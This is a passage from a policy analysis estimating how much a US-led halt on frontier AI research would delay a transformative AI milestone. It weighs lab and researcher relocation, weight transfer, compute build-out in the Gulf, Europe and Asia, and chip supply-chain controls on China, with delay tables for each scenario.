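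2. At that pace, getting to TED-AI takes a rise in research capacity of 1.828/0.59, or 3.1.
3. Capacity is already 2 when work resumes at month 12, so TED-AI arrives when it reaches 5.1, at month 28. The global delay is ten months.

On Parrack's compute ratio, China would also reach that point at about month 28, so the moved laboratory would not shorten the delay. But the laboratory would limit the delay if China were slower. For example, it would cut a 20-month delay in half.

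The table gives the delay for other moves, provided that nobody else reaches TED-AI first.

| Share of American frontier research compute that moves | Delay if work resumes after one year (months) | Delay if work resumes after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 27 |
| 5% | 14 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 25% | 6 | 13 |

The delay depends as much on the assumed growth in compute as on the share of compute a laboratory keeps. A laboratory that restarted after a year with a tenth of its compute, and could never buy another chip, would take until month 39, a delay of 21 months.

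If American researchers joined Chinese companies and sped up the companies' research by a fifth, the ten-month delay would shrink to about seven and a half months.

### The company and its staff

Registering a foreign subsidiary takes days or weeks. Moving a parent company takes months, since shareholders have to approve the move and tax authorities scrutinise it. Neither step would free a company from American law while its chips, customers and most of its staff remained in the United States. Congress could also write a halt that bound American citizens and American-owned companies wherever they worked, as American anti-bribery law does. The Commerce Department set a precedent in the chip industry in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese companies make advanced chips.

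Access to capital also ties AI firms to the United States. In the March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht considers whether Anthropic could leave for Europe after its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, ideally before OpenAI did, and Leicht argues that moving would have meant restarting that process on an exchange with less capital.

Researchers can leave faster than companies, and the government has little power to stop them. Most would need only a visa and a job, which might take a few months. Foreign researchers could go home, where American law would restrict them much less. An export control might even push them out, because researchers barred from frontier work in the United States would have a good reason to look for it elsewhere. The directive that Anthropic received on 12 June barred every foreign national from using Fable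 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Researchers who left without the weights would have to rebuild the frontier model before they could improve on it. xAI, founded in 2023, took about two years to get close to the frontier, even with experienced staff and one of the world's largest computing clusters. A new foreign laboratory is therefore unlikely to matter in the first two years of a halt unless it gets the weights. But researchers who joined an established Chinese company would be useful immediately.

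### Model weights

Model weights are the easiest thing to move. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 40 minutes.

The American government can use the law almost as quickly. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports a claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious, but it complied the same day by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says this was the first time the United States is known to have used export controls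 on a particular frontier model.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could share either model with a foreign national anywhere in the world. The department could send the same letter to every frontier company on the day a halt began. Wilful violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison, which should deter executives who live in the United States but is less of a threat to foreign engineers who leave and don't plan to return.

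The courts might limit this power. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. If they do, the Constitution would restrict how the government licenses them. Michael cites the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, but the United States dropped most of those in 2000. By then, foreign companies were selling strong encryption.

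A law also cannot recover a copy of a model that has already left the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A company that saw a halt coming could publish its best model the day before, store a copy at a foreign data centre while that was still legal, or give one to a friendly government. The Trump administration has not released its framework for approving new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. To prevent such transfers, a government planning a halt would have to control the weights before announcing it.

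### Training compute

Compute is the slowest to move. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates how long a large AI data centre takes to start running once it has permits and a plan for its power.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
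| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures leave out the search for a site, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. Exceptional projects go faster. The first phase of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running in 13 months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Even at Abilene's pace, a laboratory that started building on the day of the halt would not have the new data centre running within the first year.

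The site would also have to be very large. In December 2025, the Abilene data center was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. If each of those chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, 610,000 H100-equivalents would need about half a gigawatt. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the same tenth would be four times as large and need about two gigawatts, or somewhat less with newer chips. For comparison, Anthropic's largest campus, which Amazon is building, is planned for 2.2 gigawatts.

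A laboratory that moved abroad would have to rent existing compute to restart within a year. About 18% of the world's AI compute, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China. The laboratory in the example would need a sixth of that and would have to outbid the current users.

Companies could also ship chips out of American data centres. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of what a data centre costs to build, so most of its value is portable. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If taking it apart and moving it stopped that income for six months, the owner would lose about $1.2 billion. Since a halt lets companies keep selling their existing models, owners would have little reason to move their chips.

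New chips are a bigger problem for a halt than old ones. If compute doubles every six months, three quarters of the chips in use after a year will have been made during that year. American AI companies would probably order fewer chips once they could no longer train new models, and Nvidia would want to sell them elsewhere.

The US government could prevent those sales, because Nvidia is an American company and needs licences to export its best chips to many countries. Leicht adds that the government could also block a company that had moved abroad from remotely using data centres in the United States. November's limits on rented chips suggest that the government is willing to regulate access as well as shipments, though it has been licensing H200 sales to China. Using these powers during a halt would deny Nvidia foreign customers just as it was losing domestic ones.

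### Where a laboratory could go

The United Arab Emirates is the most plausible host. It builds faster than any other country in the Carnegie study, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abu Dhabi is planned for one gigawatt. With GB200 chips, it would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of American frontier compute a year after the halt under the growth assumption used here. If the whole site were running and switched to research at that point, the delay would be at most 14 months.

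Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the Gulf has enough electricity to host the world's AI industry. Its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. But a single laboratory drawing two gigawatts continuously would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 2% of what the Gulf produces, so electricity supply would not prevent one from moving there.

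War is a more serious obstacle. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and it has also threatened the Stargate site. The Carnegie study finds that a long conflict, with a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs, would drop the Emirates from first to sixth among the ten countries it compares.

The Gulf states also depend on the United States for advanced chips. Washington has required licences to export them there since 2023, and could make any new licence conditional on observing the halt. It would have less control over chips already in place, but American companies run many of the sites and would be breaking American law if they trained a frontier model there.

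Asia has more power but builds more slowly. India generates about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year and offers data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, but Colt, an American company according to the Carnegie study, took six years after buying the land to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. The study identified no large AI cluster in operation in South Korea. New data centres wait almost three years for a grid connection in Malaysia and more than five around Tokyo. A laboratory that moved to Asia would do better to rent chips already in the region, as Chinese companies do.

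Canada and Finland rank close behind the United States as places to build. Britain and the European Union have the researchers but much less compute, so they would suit relocating staff better than training runs.

### What companies have done under pressure

Some American data-centre developers respond to local bans or opposition by choosing a neighbouring district with weaker rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Its example is a project that met resistance in Memphis, though not a ban, and moved across the state line into Mississippi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of America's building speed to developers' freedom to choose a friendlier state. They also mention reports of developers choosing Belgium over Germany because of the wait to connect to the German grid.

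These moves were easy because the developers gave up little. A company that crosses from Tennessee into Mississippi keeps its staff, suppliers and customers, and remains under the same export law. Most such projects also move before installing any chips. The moves are therefore good evidence that a ban in one American state would fail, but they tell us little about a national ban. AI Now itself concludes that local bans need a federal ban to support them.

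Anthropic's disputes with Washington are a closer test of whether firms would move. After the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, the British government drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing, Reuters reported in April, citing the Financial Times. One person familiar with the talks called the listing aspirational and unlikely, according to PYMNTS. The London office did grow, and *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion* describes new premises with room for 800 people, four times the staff there at the time. But the company and its main training sites stayed in the United States.

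The June directive was harsher because it took away Anthropic's two best models. Fortune (2026) reported that European politicians called for independence from American AI, and that one German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to team up with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Anthropic instead negotiated, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

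Companies that threatened to leave over regulation have mostly stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a milder one a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. Elon Musk did move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas in 2024 after objecting to a California law, but xAI's researchers stayed in the Bay Area.

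### How much of the industry would leave

A halt would give these companies far more reason to leave than the AI Act, the California bills or the June directive did, because it would stop their main work indefinitely. The Act and the bills would have raised their costs, and the directive lasted less than three weeks.

A halt would also remove one of Leicht's main reasons for thinking Anthropic would stay. In March, a company that left would have fallen behind American rivals that were about to open new clusters. During a halt, those rivals would be paused, and the first company to restart abroad would have only Chinese competitors. Its investors might accept a worse stock exchange to gain that advantage.

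Leicht's other two reasons would still apply. No country outside the United States and China has enough spare compute for a frontier laboratory, and the US government can cut off a company that leaves from American chips. Money alone would not overcome these obstacles quickly. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. American technology companies are spending more than that on data centres in 2026 alone.

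The legal barrier may weaken over time. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the June controls were hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. At the start of a halt, no foreign company would have a model comparable to the best American ones. Once Chinese companies had caught up, perhaps after seven to nine months, keeping the American weights in the country would protect very little, and American companies would press harder for permission to work abroad.

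The most likely early loss is therefore people, some of whom would join companies that already have chips. Restarting a laboratory with 5% to 10% of American frontier compute would probably take at least two years, and would be possible only if Washington let it buy chips. Such a restart would cap the global delay at 16 to 19 months, lowering the top of the 10-to-20-month range but not the bottom. If the government stopped the halted companies from training at their foreign sites and kept control of new chips, relocation would shorten the delay mainly by helping China.

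## What the United Kingdom and the European Union would add

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a joint halt by the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, so the delays given here are new calculations. If the UK and the EU joined, they would add direct delay only if a developer there could reach the milestone before China. The strongest candidate is Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

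### Whether an American halt already covers London

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts three notable AI models from Europe in 2024, against 15 from China and 40 from the United States. Europe's count excludes Google DeepMind because it is part of an American company. An American halt could cover DeepMind for the same reason.

The nearest precedent is June's export-control order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). If Google received such an order with no exemption, its non-American staff in London would lose access to its best models the same day.

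However, the order might not survive in court. London researchers can work on a model that stays on a server in the United States, and the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, and the law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada has sued over the June order. Export controls would also leave the laboratory free to build a new model from scratch, as long as it used no controlled American technology.

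Congress could close both gaps by forbidding Google to train frontier models anywhere, including through companies it owns. American sanctions on Cuba already apply to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The laboratory would also struggle to continue without Google's computers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five times what the whole European Union hosts.

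Britain could resist an American law that halted DeepMind's work. In 1996 the European Union, which then included Britain, forbade its companies to comply with American sanctions on Cuba, and a British law of 1980 lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign trade measures that harm British interests. But ministers would use that power only if they wanted DeepMind to carry on. If Britain stayed out of the halt without resisting it, a well-written American law would still stop DeepMind, but not British researchers who resigned and founded a new company in London. Those researchers are the main people British membership would add to the halt.

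### Mistral and the distance to China

The leading independent developer in Europe is Mistral, in Paris. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that its best model was 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. They cited estimates that China was only 3 to 6 months behind the United States. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's model scored 75.3%, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.1.

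Mistral has improved since. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 on its Intelligence Index and the older Medium 3.5 a score of 5. These scores don't convert into a lag in months. But Mistral also offers its customers GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI tested in July, a hint that its own models have not made Chinese ones unnecessary.

Mistral is unlikely to overtake the Chinese companies soon because it has too little money. Its revenue was $30 million in 2024 and was expected to reach $60 million in 2025, while OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025. EU start-ups received about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. The essay *America First* goes further and calls China the only country besides the United States with a serious AI sector.

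### Compute and power

American laboratories could also move to Europe to escape a halt, but they would find little computing power there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon campus for Anthropic in Indiana. The European Union hosts just under 5% of the world's AI compute, or at most about a million H100-equivalents. A laboratory restarting with a tenth of American frontier compute, as in the earlier example, would need three fifths of that.

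New sites would come too late to help. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan for large publicly supported clusters, in June 2025, the same month OpenAI's data centre in Texas received its first chips. A year later, construction had not begun on any gigafactory. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cited a forecast that the gigafactories and France's own projects would together supply perhaps 2% of the world's compute in 2027.

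European industry also paid 158% more for electricity than American industry did in 2023. Yet the wait for permits and grid connections probably deters builders more than the price. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Grid connections take roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of Britain. Relocating to Europe would therefore be slow, and closing it to laboratories would still leave them a faster option in the Gulf.

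### Researchers

Europe is much stronger in AI researchers. In 2022 about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8% in Britain, compared with 12% in China. These figures count researchers whose papers the most selective conferences accept.

If a tenth of the European researchers joined Chinese companies during a halt, China would have 13% more top researchers. By the earlier rule for extra researchers, this would speed up Chinese research by 6% and shorten the global delay by less than a month. Far more would have to move to China to change the estimate much, and few have done so to date. Most of the best researchers who leave Europe go to the United States, and a halt would remove the jobs that attract them.

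A joint halt could forbid such moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement with "do-not-assist" duties that still apply to people when they go abroad. Under rules like these, a French researcher who helped a Chinese company train a frontier model would be breaking French law. That would deter people who hoped to return, and the rules would also bind the many researchers in Europe whom an American law could not cover.

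### Rules for the European market

The European Union can regulate foreign developers who want to sell to its 440 million people. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trains it. During a halt, the European Union could ban the sale of any model more capable than those American companies had when the halt began.

However, a ban on sales would not stop a Chinese company from training the model. Meta's experience under the data-protection rules is a fair guide. In June 2024 it stopped using Europeans' data for AI training after a complaint and pressure from the Irish regulator, but kept training its models on other data. A ban would also cost Chinese companies little, because they earn little from AI anywhere. Anyone in Europe could still download a model whose weights a Chinese company had published.

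A British and European ban on Chinese models would matter mainly after those models had passed the American ones. European customers would otherwise switch to the better Chinese models and help pay for further Chinese research. The ban would keep that money with the halted companies, which might then complain less about the halt.

### How much longer the delay would be

The table shows how long each possible European developer would take to reach TED-AI if it stayed outside the halt. The estimates come from Gan's equations, with the same assumptions as before, including a permanent American halt, and with compute growing everywhere at the American rate. The company in the third row and the two merged projects start 12 months behind. The figure of 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total, is only an illustration.

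| Developer outside the halt | Compute relative to OpenAI's | Global delay if nobody else is faster (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, with all its present compute | 0.91 | Less than 1 |
| London team with an American frontier model and 200,000 H100-equivalents | 0.11 | 14 |
| European company with 200,000 H100-equivalents | 0.11 | 17 |
| Merged project with two thirds of the EU's compute, ready at once | 0.38 | 9 |
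| The same project, ready after two years | 0.38 | 13 |

The halt would fail badly only in the first row's case, where it applies only to work on American soil and Google can keep supplying London with compute. There would then be almost no delay without Britain, and British membership would add ten months or more. American law can prevent this as long as it covers subsidiaries.

Otherwise, the delay Europe would add by joining the halt depends on China. On Parrack's compute ratio, a Chinese company reaches TED-AI ten months late, before any of the others except a merged European project that was ready at once. That project would get there only a month before the Chinese company, and it would probably have to take over data centres that American cloud companies run. If China took 20 months instead, European membership would add three months by stopping a company like the one in the third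 row, or six by stopping a London team that had kept an American model. A laboratory that restarted in the Gulf could undo much of that gain.

A halt by all three would therefore delay TED-AI by about 10 to 20 months, the same range as for the United States alone. The United Kingdom and the European Union would most likely add no direct delay. This result hardly depends on how far behind Mistral is, since with a lag of 18 months instead of 12, the company in the third row would reach TED-AI only about a month later.

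### The case for including Europe anyway

The MIRI team agrees that a halt by the leader alone is probably not enough. It wants wide membership for reasons beyond the number of models Europe produces. Any country outside an agreement is a place to hide research, and members have to pay to monitor it. Members can also put pressure on outsiders by refusing to buy their AI services and by restricting trade. But the team's plan includes both the United States and China as founders, and a coalition without China would exert much less pressure.

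European membership might still influence other countries where a laboratory could relocate. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that partners should take part in controlling advanced AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates might find it easier to join a halt that several governments had designed together, and preventing laboratories from moving there would matter more than preventing them from moving to Europe.

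There is less evidence that British and EU participation would influence China. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as an alternative to a Western-led effort to pace AI development.

The largest benefit of involving allies might be a longer American halt. In Gan's equations, TED-AI would arrive about five months late if the United States stopped for one year and then resumed, and ten months late if it stopped for two, because China would then build it first. A commitment to allies that kept the United States from resuming until the end of the second year would add five months, more than stopping Mistral is likely to. But it is doubtful that allies have this much influence, since the Trump administration spent part of 2026 denying them access to the best American models.

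Britain could also help check that companies were obeying the halt. Its government has at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking the technology, and its AI Security Institute already tests leading American models. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but started with a budget of only €46 million, less than half the British institute's.

### Proposals for Europe to go first

Some campaigners want other countries to act without waiting for the United States. eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, presents a plan for middle powers to sign a binding agreement against superintelligence, which doesn't assume that the United States or China would cooperate at first. The argument is that these countries can't compete in the race, and that their alternative is a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. Other advocates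 want Britain, France and the EU to found an open coalition and announce in advance which AI projects they would act against.

A European halt alone would barely delay the frontier. A British ban could interrupt DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move projects to California, and OpenAI and Anthropic would continue. European threats against American projects would not be very credible, since Negele and colleagues point out that Europe depends on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. Going first would be useful mainly because it would give other governments a text to sign, which would matter most if an accident suddenly made them want one.

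Other proposals would instead have Europe speed up its own AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, to pool their resources so that they can reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint says that these countries can still afford the cost of training, "but the window is closing". An American halt would give them more time. It would also strengthen the case for the project, because European governments could no longer expect better models from American companies and might not want to depend on Chinese ones.

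A halt that left Europe out could thus create a competitor that doesn't exist today. It would probably form slowly, given the state of the gigafactories and Europe's divisions. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, and the EU signed only in late June 2026. Inviting Europe into the halt from the start would be easier than trying to stop a European project later. But the invitation would have to let Europe write its own law, since a Commission spokesman told Axios that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation".

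## A halt backed by every country in the chip supply chain

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have no AI developer close to the frontier, so adding them to the halt would directly stop very little AI work. Their participation matters because, together with the Netherlands and the United States, they make the tools, processors and memory that China can't yet replace. A halt backed by all five countries would probably delay TED-AI by 20 to 30 months, compared with 10 to 20 months for the United States alone. If they also managed to cut China's chip factories off from foreign tools and repairs, the delay might reach 30 to almost 48 months.

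Some of these controls have been in force for years. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine there. The earlier estimate of China's research speed, a quarter to a half of the American pace, already reflects those controls, so only what a coalition adds to them should count toward the delay it causes.

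### How an AI chip is made, and who controls each step

A modern AI chip is a package in which logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data.

Chip production starts with design. Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, and the largest suppliers of that software are American. But Huawei designs its own AI chips, so design is not China's weakest step.

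The next step, lithography, prints the circuits. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make the densest chips, and only ASML builds them. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure, and chipmakers can reach the 7-nanometre class by exposing the same layer several times. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines.

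Other tools then etch the pattern, deposit new layers and inspect the result. Most of the leading makers of these tools are American or Japanese, and Japan also dominates photoresist. TSMC in Taiwan owns most of the factories that make the best logic dies, with Samsung in South Korea some way behind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

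South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung control about 85% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The last step, packaging, joins the dies and the memory on an interposer, a silicon base with very dense wiring. TSMC also leads in packaging, but Huawei's plans for the next two years depend on Chinese companies doing it well.

| Step | Main holders | What China could gain if they stayed out |
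|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Current versions of the tools |
| Lithography | Netherlands | More machines for 7-nanometre chips and, with EUV, much denser ones |
| Other tools and photoresist | United States, Japan | Substitutes for many American tools, and spare parts |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Logic dies about twice as dense as SMIC's |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Relief from its tightest shortage |
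| Packaging | Taiwan | Larger and more reliable packages |

Taiwan's absence would do the most damage, because China could order finished logic dies and avoid its problems with lithography. It has done so before. Many of the dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 reportedly came from TSMC. South Korea's absence would help China fastest, by letting it buy HBM. Before the United States banned HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A Dutch or Japanese defection would take longer to help China, which would first have to install the machines and learn to run them, but the resulting factories would keep producing for many years.

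### Growth stops before compute falls

Under a chip embargo, chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years, so China's compute would stop growing long before it shrank.

The exception is the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which by ChinaTalk's count make up about a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents they use. Cutting off the rented chips would leave China with 64% of its compute and, under Gan's square-root rule, slow its research by a fifth. If the leading Chinese developer lost the same share of its compute, the delay would grow from ten months to 13.

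The coalition's other options would limit growth in China's supply of AI chips, and they take longer to work the further up the supply chain they apply. A ban on finished chips ends imports at once. A ban on components such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stops Chinese companies from assembling chips once their stocks of those components run out. A ban on chipmaking tools limits how many factories China can add, so it has little effect for a year or more, but it is the hardest of the three to get around.

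China's existing factories are vulnerable too, because their foreign machines need maintenance and spare parts. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering in August for the annual defence bill, would use American law to force the Netherlands and Japan to stop providing maintenance and parts for export-controlled equipment in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group thinks the machines would degrade and eventually fail. This could reduce China's output of new chips, though the chips it had already made would still run.

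### How soon China could supply itself

In 2025 the AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay China's chip independence to the late 2030s.

China seems to be producing older lithography machines sooner than expected. In June 2026 the group expected China to produce immersion DUV machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later a state-backed company in Shanghai had started series production, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. The chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines this year.

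The forecast may still prove right about commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) likewise describes a move towards limited commercial use.

EUV is much further off. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15-watt light source, while those in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred watts. Langdao Silex says 90% of its source is Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to solve. The light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and according to James, China's prototype of a complete EUV machine has not produced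 any chips. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious. Epoch AI expects no Chinese-made advanced lithography before 2030, which would leave SMIC unable to go beyond the 5-nanometre class this decade.

For now, memory limits Chinese output more than lithography does. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Assuming more realistic shares of that capacity, Rhodium Group estimates enough dies for 1.2 million to more than 6 million chips in 2027. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only about 240,000 of those chips will use Chinese HBM. Half of the total will use slower memory, and most of the others will use stockpiled foreign HBM, which should run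 out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028.

Some forecasts sound more favourable to China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, since Chinese demand is far smaller than American supply. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below will grow by 46% a year until 2035. China could then meet 66% of its demand, up from 8% in 2025.

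At 46% growth a year, supply doubles every 22 months. The forecast also depends on SMIC raising its yield, the share of dies that work. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* gives the assumed yields as 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. TSMC's yields can exceed 90%. If Goldman is right, China will still depend on foreign chips in 2035, which is closer to the late end of the AI Futures Project's range than to the early end.

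A halt doesn't have to last until Chinese independence, though, and China doesn't need independence to end the delay. It only needs enough compute to finish the remaining research. For that purpose, Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is a misleading measure, because American companies would no longer be using Nvidia's chips to train anything stronger. The rate at which China's own stock grows is more useful, and it can be estimated roughly:

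1. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory in the spring. Adding Huawei's whole output for 2026 gives at most 2.7 million at the end of the year.
2. Huawei gets roughly two thirds of Chinese HBM. If it can make a million H100-equivalents a year from that by 2028, all Chinese designers together can make about 1.5 million.
3. Even if they managed this in both 2027 and 2028, the stock would reach only 5.7 million. At that rate it takes about 22 months to double.

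Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Without foreign chips or memory, China's compute would therefore grow at little more than a quarter of that rate until the end of 2028.

After that, growth could be fast again. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers raise their HBM capacity 18-fold in four years, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough electricity in 2030 to match American compute, even with less efficient chips. But the new memory factories would need many tools, and foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. Denying China chips and memory would therefore keep its growth slow for a few years, and denying it tools could keep it slow for longer.

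Japan and the United States may lose some of their control over chipmaking tools before then. Since early 2024 the five largest Chinese toolmakers have increased their sales by 36% a year, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen slightly. Naura, which makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines, overtook Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA in sales in China at the end of 2025.

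### What slower growth does to the delay

In Gan's test, halving the growth of China's research capacity added only 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Slower growth delays TED-AI by much more. The delays below are new calculations from Gan's equations, assuming the same permanent American halt as before.

With Gan's fitted follower, whose own research runs at 0.131 of the American pace, the arithmetic for halved growth goes as follows:

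1. Chinese compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, so research capacity doubles every 24 months instead of every 12.
2. Slower doubling halves the rise in capacity that a given amount of research requires. China needs a rise of 0.914/0.131, or about 7, after it has caught up.
3. It catches up at month 13.3, when capacity is 1.47. It reaches TED-AI when capacity is about 8.45, and 24 × log₂ 8.45 = 74 months.

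American companies would have needed 18 months, so the delay is 56 months (4.7 years). With normal growth, the delay is 30 months (2.5 years).

If Chinese compute stopped growing, research would speed up only as the AI systems improved. An American company with frozen compute would need 31.7 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, and a follower at 0.131 of its pace would need 242 months. With another 15 months for catching up, the follower would reach TED-AI in month 257, almost 20 years late.

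According to the earlier sections, China is probably a stronger follower than this. The next table therefore includes two speeds derived from Parrack's compute ratios, 0.33 if each country pools all its compute and 0.53 if one leading company in each country does the work. All three followers start six months behind.

| Time for Chinese compute to double | Delay at 0.13 of the American pace (months) | Delay at 0.33 (months) | Delay at 0.53 (months) |
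|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (no new denial) | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| 12 months | 56 | 30 | 20 |
| 24 months | 89 | 46 | 29 |
| Never doubles | 239 | 87 | 50 |

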